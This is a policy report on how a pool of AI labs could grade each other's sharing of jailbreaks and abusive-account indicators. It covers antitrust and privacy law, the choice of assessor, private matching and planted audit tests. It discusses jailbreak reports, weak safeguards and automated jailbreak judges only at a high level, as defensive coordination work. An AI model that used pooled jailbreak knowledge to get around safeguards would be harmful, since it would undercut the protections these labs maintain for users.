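*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), an announcement from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google, the health sector's ISAC and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund among the bill's supporters. Neither senator's announcement names any of the forum's other five members as a supporter. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues in both announcements that companies with a lawful way to coordinate "lose the excuse for staying silent". A lawful way to coordinate would make free-riding easier to diagnose, because an assessor could give less weight to a lab's claim that antitrust lawyers had stopped it from sharing.

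Schnabel and Crane also support the bill and think it highly unlikely that companies could abuse it. They aren't neutral, since they developed an earlier proposal on the subject and their organisation advised the sponsors' offices.

Most of the criticism concerns the bill's second exemption, which covers not the sharing of misuse indicators but agreements to delay or limit AI development or release after notice to the Justice Department. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and for an exemption that would let rivals coordinate it. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption. He said this was his personal opinion.

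Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration reacted similarly to a broad exemption for a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. These objections are much stronger against an agreement to release fewer products than against an exchange of jailbreaks.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the unnamed antitrust experts asked about coordinated rollouts opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Scoring carries the same risk, because a pool could set a minimum contribution that only the largest labs could meet.

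Another expert cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence for engineers who had agreed not to compete on price. A pool that had to defend a penalty should therefore explain how the penalty discourages free-riding and keeps the shared information useful. A general claim that it makes AI safer might carry little weight.

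Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver for the three companies to coordinate on safety. His position would make it harder for OpenAI to blame antitrust law if its contributions to the pool scored poorly.

But labs still risk private lawsuits. Within a week of Lehane's remarks, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit doesn't show that anyone broke the law, but agency guidance would not have prevented it.

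The bill had not become law by late November 2026. Claims Journal cites an unnamed source who said that Congress had folded it into the annual defence bill, but also calls the odds of any AI proposal passing in 2026 slim. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators "had secured" the exemption earlier in the year, so it is unclear whether the provision was still in the defence bill. The full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A pool that starts scoring now should assume that it has no exemption for AI risks beyond the 2015 Act.

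### What a score tells competitors

Even a lawful score can reveal more than a lab intended. Suppose a pool publishes the total number of abusive accounts each lab reported and, to be fair to small labs, the number per million users. If Lab A reported 600 accounts, or 4 per million users, its rivals can divide 600 by 4 and learn that it has 150 million users, a figure it may never have disclosed.

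Other measures reveal other secrets:

| What the pool publishes | What a rival can learn | A safer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Total reports and reports per million users | The number of users | Whether the lab met its own minimum |
| Which labs' models a jailbreak worked on | Who has weak safeguards | Each lab sees only its own result |
| Days between an attack and its detection | How good the lab's monitoring is | A median for the whole pool |
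| How the lab found the accounts | Its detection method | A pattern to search for, without the method behind it |

The drawback of the last alternative is that recipients may need to know how a lab found a pattern before they trust it. The pool could give full credit for a pattern that recipients have tested successfully, whether or not the lab explained its method.

Removing the labs' names doesn't help much in a pool of six. If only two labs report biological jailbreaks and the pool publishes a total of 15, the lab that reported 11 knows that the other reported 4. Members can also recognise a lab by its speciality or by a sudden rise in its reports after a product launch.

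In a 1996 statement on health care, the US antitrust agencies said they would normally not challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers took part, and none supplied more than 25% of any figure. The agencies have since withdrawn the statement, so it no longer offers any assurance, but its conditions are still a useful rule of thumb. A six-lab pool in which two labs supplied nearly everything would break the 25% limit. A neutral assessor could keep the details and tell each lab only its own results.

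### Users' prompts and data

What labs share about their users can affect people who have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example of a behaviour pattern, a lab that sent its whole list of flagged accounts to five rivals would expose nearly 10,000 innocent customers in order to report 180 abusers. The lab could share the pattern itself without exposing any of them.

The 2015 Act requires a company, before it shares an indicator, to remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. For items outside the 2015 Act, a lab has to consider other laws, such as the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when providers of certain communication and storage services may disclose the contents of users' messages. One exception covers disclosures needed to protect the provider's own rights or property. Lawyers can disagree about whether that law applies to chatbot prompts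 and how far the exception goes. A lab must also follow its own privacy policy, since the FTC can treat a broken promise as deception.

A score that gave points for every piece of context would reward a lab for adding a user's name, email address and full conversation history. The pool should give no points for personal details that recipients don't need, and it could reject reports that contain them.

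Fingerprints reduce the privacy problem but don't remove it, because anyone who can guess a prompt can compute its fingerprint and check for a match. The fingerprint of a short or common prompt may therefore reveal its text. This matters more for a question that contains someone's name than for a long jailbreak.

### EU competition and data protection law

All six forum members do business in Europe, where the rules differ. EU competition law prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Even one exchange of commercially sensitive information can break the law. If a company receives such information from a competitor and stays in the market, EU courts presume that it uses the information. A lab that learned a rival's user numbers from a score sheet would therefore have to rebut that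 presumption, even if it had never asked for them.

An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it produces real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. The third condition favours broad scores over detailed rankings, because a ranking is hard to justify if telling a lab that it "met the minimum" encourages as much sharing. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, encourages companies to exchange threat information, but it has no antitrust exemption like the one in the 2015 Act.

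The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, which includes email addresses and often internet addresses. A lab needs a legal basis for sharing such data and would probably rely on its "legitimate interests". It would then have to show that the sharing is necessary and that the user's interests don't outweigh its own. The regulation's preamble lists network security and fraud prevention as possible legitimate interests, so a report on ordinary fraud may have a clearer basis in EU data protection law than in the Schiff-Banks bill.

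Labs must also tell users about this kind of sharing and meet extra conditions before they send data outside Europe. The GDPR has stricter rules for data about criminal offences, so describing what an account did is safer than calling its owner a criminal.

In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the person. The ruling might help a lab that shares prompt fingerprints, but labs usually share them to lead recipients to customers of their own, and a recipient that finds such a customer can probably identify someone.

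The GDPR also requires companies to delete personal data that they no longer need, so an assessor rechecking a grade a year later may find that the account details behind it are gone. When grading, the assessor should therefore record which tests the report passed and how many accounts recipients confirmed, since those facts can be kept without naming any user.

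## Choosing the assessor and auditing the scores

To be graded, the labs in a pool have to show an assessor their jailbreaks, discovery dates and account details. The assessor then knows more about the industry's weak points than any single lab does. Park and colleagues, who worked on the QoI score, warn that with only one assessor, every member has to trust it fully and the scoring stops if it fails. They suggest that the pool use several assessors and combine their separate scores into a consensus.

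They also considered making every member an assessor, but called it implausible because each would need its own reference data. Yet they later write that their system would ideally be run by every member. That could work if someone gave all the members the same reference dataset, but the members would then have to trust whoever built it.

### Five possible assessors

The entries below are inferences from how each kind of assessor would work, and the costs are only rough comparisons.

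| Assessor | Access it needs | Conflict of interest | Cost | Who could hear an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow members | One another's reports | Severe, since every rater competes with the lab it rates | Low in fees, high in analysts' time | The pool's staff |
| The pool's own staff | All reports, and test access to every lab's models | Moderate, since the members pay their salaries | Several full-time specialists | An outside evaluator |
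| An outside evaluator | The same, under contract | Moderate if it also sells services to the labs | High for each report | A second evaluator |
| A government centre | The same, with legal safeguards for what it holds | It may also regulate the labs or buy from them | Low in fees, high in legal review | A separate office, and perhaps a court |
| An automatic system | Reports in a standard format, and models to test on | Depends on who chose its settings | High to build, low for each report | A person |

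Other members know best whether a report helped them, but they have a motive to deny it. Suppose a report deserves 8 points out of 10. Three of the five other labs give it 8, and two give it 2 to lower a rival's score. The average falls to 5.6, while the median (the middle score) stays at 8. If a third lab also gives it 2, the median drops to 2. Members should therefore supply evidence and leave the grading to someone else.

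The pool's staff already handle the reports, so using them as assessors adds few new places from which a jailbreak could leak. But a lab that dislikes its score could threaten to cut its funding for the pool. The pool could reduce that risk by fixing the assessor's budget several years ahead.

Outside evaluators such as FAR.AI and SecureBio already test models from several developers. An evaluator that hopes to sell a developer its next safety test may hesitate to give that developer a low score, so the assessor's contract should bar such sales for as long as it runs.

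An automatic system for judging jailbreaks may not be neutral, because it would probably use a language model as the judge, and the strongest language models belong to the labs under review. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of judge. One attack scored 96.0% with one automated judge and 2.7% with another. Software is better suited to finding exact duplicates, checking dates and spotting empty fields.

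The pool could sensibly leave those routine checks to software and the grading to an outside evaluator. A second evaluator could hear appeals and regrade a random sample without seeing the first grades. This is less than the full consensus that Park and colleagues propose, but each additional assessor needs copies of dangerous material, which creates another place it could be stolen from. The pool could reserve full consensus for decisions with serious consequences, such as expulsion.

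### What the US government has on offer

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 ordered an ISAC for AI, which would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House's cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation share the job.

In February 2026, Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, said a draft memo was moving through the agencies and that he knew of no timeline. He called the memo "pre-decisional" in Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said officials were still working out how to balance government and industry leadership, and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres.

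It has also become less clear which agency AI developers should deal with. In October 2026, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force.

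A second possibility is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House (2026) launched in July under an executive order from June. It brings AI developers together with companies that provide essential services. It includes developers of open-source models, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), but the White House cyber director did not say which ones.

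Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions the announcement left open, including who takes part, what they commit to and how long they keep findings among themselves. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), CISA narrowed the programme in August to sorting reports and removing duplicates before the reports enter an existing vulnerability coordination system.

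Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI models find in other people's software, so a jailbreak or a list of abusive accounts falls outside its purpose. Its experience with duplicate reports might still help a pool shared by AI labs. But duplicate jailbreaks may be harder to identify, because two versions of one may have no words in common, while reports of the same software flaw point to the same code.

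The third body, ANCHOR-CI, is a set of councils where officials and infrastructure operators discuss threats. It replaces an advisory council that the Department of Homeland Security had shut down more than a year earlier. CISA appoints the members, and the department has exempted the councils from the federal law on open advisory meetings, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. ANCHOR-CI's initial term is two years, according to the HIPAA Journal's *ANCHOR-CI Framework Strengthens Partnerships and Information Sharing to Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

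The exemption would help keep a discussion of scores private, but it would not protect a lab from a lawsuit. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that the new charter omits the old council's liability protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry leaders had counted on those protections when they spoke candidly about vulnerabilities. AI labs discussing their own jailbreaks would have at least as much reason to be cautious.

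Labs can already report AI incidents and vulnerabilities to the government voluntarily, under a playbook that CISA released in January 2025. Neither the playbook nor any of the three bodies has a plan to grade contributors. The Frontier Model Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, and a government assessor would make that separation less clear. An agency might be better suited to confirming a particular fact for the assessor, such as whether a group of accounts belongs to a foreign intelligence service.

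### How a lab can see its score without seeing its rivals' scores

Antitrust law is one reason to keep each lab's score from its competitors. The assessor can send each lab its own score, the reasons for it and a rough picture of the group, such as "most labs scored between 40 and 70". Even a group average can reveal one lab's score. Suppose six labs average 50 points, and the average rises to 55 when a seventh joins. If the first six scores have not changed, the total has risen from 300 to 385, so everyone can work out that the seventh lab scored 85. Publishing wide ranges once a year makes this calculation much harder.

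The assessor also has to find overlaps, because a lab earns less for an indicator that other members already had. It could ask each lab for fingerprints of its entries and compare those. This gives little privacy for internet addresses, because the older, still common type has only about 4.3 billion possible values. Anyone with an ordinary computer could fingerprint them all in under an hour and look up the originals.

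Private set intersection is safer because it lets two parties find the entries they share without revealing the rest. In one version, each lab scrambles the entries with its own secret number, and the result is the same whichever lab scrambles them first.

Suppose an address has the fingerprint 5. Lab A's secret number is 3, so it calculates 5³, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10, to Lab B. Lab B's secret number is 7, so it calculates 10⁷, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 14. If Lab B holds the same address, it also starts from 5. It calculates 5⁷ and sends the remainder, 17, to Lab A, which calculates 17³ and gets a remainder of 14. The two results match, so the labs have the same address. Real systems use far larger numbers, which make it impractical to work backwards to the original entry.

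A dishonest lab could still enter thousands of guesses to learn which addresses a rival is watching. To prevent this, the labs could send the fully scrambled lists to the assessor, which would count the matches and tell each lab only the effect on its own score. The assessor should also limit how many entries a lab can submit for comparison.

These methods find only exact matches, so a lab that sent a thousand rewordings of one jailbreak would seem to have contributed a thousand exclusive items.

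Fingerprinting short runs of words helps a little. A 12-word prompt contains eight runs of five words. Changing the sixth word alters five of those runs and leaves three that still match, so the assessor would notice a partial overlap. But a translation or a thorough paraphrase leaves no matching runs, so for jailbreaks the assessor has to see the prompts and use the filter test described earlier, on computers that keep the text away from the other labs. Private matching is better suited to addresses, payment details and files, which attackers often reuse unchanged.

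### Marked files sent to 30 security vendors

An honest assessor can still give a high score to a lab that holds back its best material, because the assessor grades only what the lab submits. Auditors need to know what a member saw and did not share. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure this in cybersecurity. As cited earlier, they found that 67% of vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared their findings.

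The researchers wrote harmless programs that behaved suspiciously, like software that records keystrokes, and submitted one to each of 30 vendors. The vendors were antivirus companies, threat-information platforms and sandboxes, which run suspicious files in isolation to see what they do.

Whenever someone ran a program, it contacted a web domain that the researchers controlled. The address identified the original submission and that particular run. The program also left behind a modified copy of itself, whose code included the history of the earlier runs. If a second company ran the copy, the researchers could tell which vendor's analysis it had come from. They could also tell whether a company had run the program or only looked up the address.

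Vendors or their partners eventually ran 20 of the 30 programs, usually within half an hour of submission. Sharing was much rarer. The 17% corresponds to five vendors, though the paper's table of links shows eight, or just over a quarter, passing a file to at least one other company.

The vendors that shared were selective, and each shared less than half of the indicators it generated. Some shared a domain name but withheld the full web address or the file itself, which would have told recipients more about the threat. One antivirus vendor accounted for 213 runs, but only 16 of the resulting domains appeared on one of the two main platforms the researchers checked, and 12 on the other.

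Vendors that did share often waited hours or days. One antivirus company took about two days to pass files to a central platform. Many other companies then ran the files, and in two of three experiments the registrar eventually suspended the domain. Galloway and colleagues estimate that such delays added as much as 20% to the time before someone blocked or suspended a domain. Blocking services often acted within a day of receiving the information, while suspensions took eight to eleven days.

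The files were harmless, but an average of 27.5 antivirus engines flagged them as malicious, so good judgement probably doesn't explain most of the vendors' failure to share them. The study can't establish what does. One possible motive is commercial, because a vendor that delays sharing can offer its own customers something exclusive.

The study may also have missed some sharing. It could identify a company as a recipient only if the company ran the file or looked up the address. It also covered only free services, and paid ones often analyse files privately. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of sharing across the industry, but they are good evidence that a vendor can detect a threat quickly without telling anyone else about it.

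### Planting test items in a lab pool

An auditor could run a similar test on AI labs. Unlike the log search described earlier, it would expose a lab that saw an attack and told nobody, because the auditor knows the attack happened.

For example, the auditor could open test accounts at each lab and have them ask thousands of arithmetic puzzles overnight, evenly spaced, as someone copying a model might. If a lab bans the accounts, the auditor sees them stop working and doesn't have to rely on the lab's word that it noticed. The auditor then checks whether a report reaches the pool. Here are invented results for three labs:

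| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test campaigns planted | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Campaigns the lab detected | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Campaigns it reported | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Median delay before reporting | 1 day | 9 days | 2 days |

Labs B and C each reported four campaigns. Lab C reported everything it caught, so it needs better detection. Lab B caught 16 and withheld 12. Its lawyers may have objected to sharing them, or it may have lacked the staff to do so, so the auditor should ask why they were withheld before calling Lab B a free-rider.

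A few tests can expose heavy withholding but will often miss light withholding. If a lab detects five tests but reports only half of what it detects, it has a 3% chance of reporting all five (0.5⁵). A lab that reports 90% has a 59% chance (0.9⁵).

The auditor can continue the test at a second lab by using the same payment card there a week later. If the first lab reported the card and the second still accepts it, the report was too late or too vague, or the second lab ignored it.

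Planted items can test the assessor too. The auditor could submit a working jailbreak for a harmless question, which should get full credit; a reworded copy of it, which should get little or none; and a prompt that never worked, which should get none. The auditor could also send reports of equal quality under two labs' names to check whether the assessor favours one.

Galloway and colleagues also suggest using marked items to detect leaks, for example of material labelled TLP:AMBER. A pool could give each recipient a slightly different version of a harmless prompt. If one version appeared on a public forum, the auditor would know whose copy had leaked, unless the leaker had reworded it.

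Such tests take up other people's time. The researchers found that one submission to a site that runs many scanners could trigger 15 to 100 runs across the industry. They recommend offering a visible way to opt out, setting an end date and removing the equipment afterwards. A visible label would reveal a lab test, so members should instead consent in advance to a year of unannounced tests. The auditor should keep a sealed list of planted items, make sure they earn no points, and withdraw each one before a filter trained on it can block innocent users.

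### Measuring whether sharing protects anyone

Even when labs report everything promptly, the reports may not stop much misuse. The US government has had difficulty measuring this effect in cybersecurity. In a 2023 review of cyber threat sharing, GAO found that the national cybersecurity strategy's implementation plan lacked measures of outcomes for its sharing initiatives. GAO recommended that the White House's cyber director develop such measures, and that CISA assess whether the existing mix of sharing methods was the best.

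An outcome measure tracks what happened because of the sharing, while the AIS totals tracked only how much the service sent. A lab pool could use these four:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports acted on | Relevant reports that led to a fix or a ban, divided by all relevant reports | A recipient may make a token change |
| Time to fix | Median days from a report's arrival to a working fix | A hurried fix may block innocent requests |
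| Misuse stopped at a second lab | Confirmed abuse that the recipient had missed before the report and stopped after it | The attacker may have been about to leave anyway |
| Harm from mistakes | Innocent users whom recipients blocked because of a report | Some users leave without complaining |

Small choices in the calculation can change the result. Suppose a lab reports 40 jailbreaks, a recipient is vulnerable to 25 of them, and it fixes 20. The recipient acted on 80% of the relevant reports but only 50% of the total. The first figure better measures how the recipient responded, because the second partly depends on how many of the 40 jailbreaks worked against it.

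Time to fix can look too short if the pool leaves out reports that are still open. Suppose a lab receives ten reports, fixes six after 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 days, and still hasn't fixed the other four after three months. The median for the six is 4.5 days. Counting the four open reports as the slowest raises the median to 9 days, which is a fairer description.

Misuse stopped at a second lab is the closest of the four to the pool's purpose, and the hardest to establish. The pool can't ethically withhold warnings from some labs to compare outcomes. It can ask the lab that received a report to check whether its own systems had flagged each banned account before the report arrived. Counting the accounts that hadn't been flagged gives an upper estimate, because some of them would have come to light later anyway.

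Confirmation by many sources isn't a reliable substitute for these measures. Galloway and colleagues found no statistically meaningful link between how many scanners flagged a web address and whether anyone blocked or suspended its domain. They studied only nine domains, so they could have missed a modest link.

### Signs that scores and protection have parted

The auditor should compare trends in the scores with trends in the outcomes. Suppose a pool's results change like this over a year:

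| | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50 | 80 |
| Relevant reports acted on | 60% | 35% |
| Detected test campaigns reported | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Scores have risen by 60%, but labs report no larger a share of what they detect, and recipients use a smaller share of what they receive. The labs have most likely learned what earns points. The recipients may also have run short of staff, which would reduce their use of the reports even if the reports were no worse. Checking which reports they ignored would help to distinguish the two explanations.

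Other signs can appear before the averages move:

- Many labs finish just above the minimum, and their reports arrive in the last week of the scoring period.
- Reports have more completed fields, but recipients ask the submitters just as many questions.
- Journalists or outside researchers keep revealing abuse that a high-scoring lab had known about for months.
- Accounts that one lab banned and reported go on working at another.
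- The second evaluator's grades for a random sample are consistently lower than the first evaluator's.

Any of these can have an innocent cause. A cluster of reports at the end of a period may follow a real attack, and the second evaluator may be stricter. If several appear together, the pool should suspend score-based penalties and rewards while the auditor investigates, but labs should still receive private feedback and urgent warnings. If the auditor confirms that labs have been gaming the score, the pool should change the rule they exploited and regrade the past year's reports under the new one before it lets the score affect fees or votes again.
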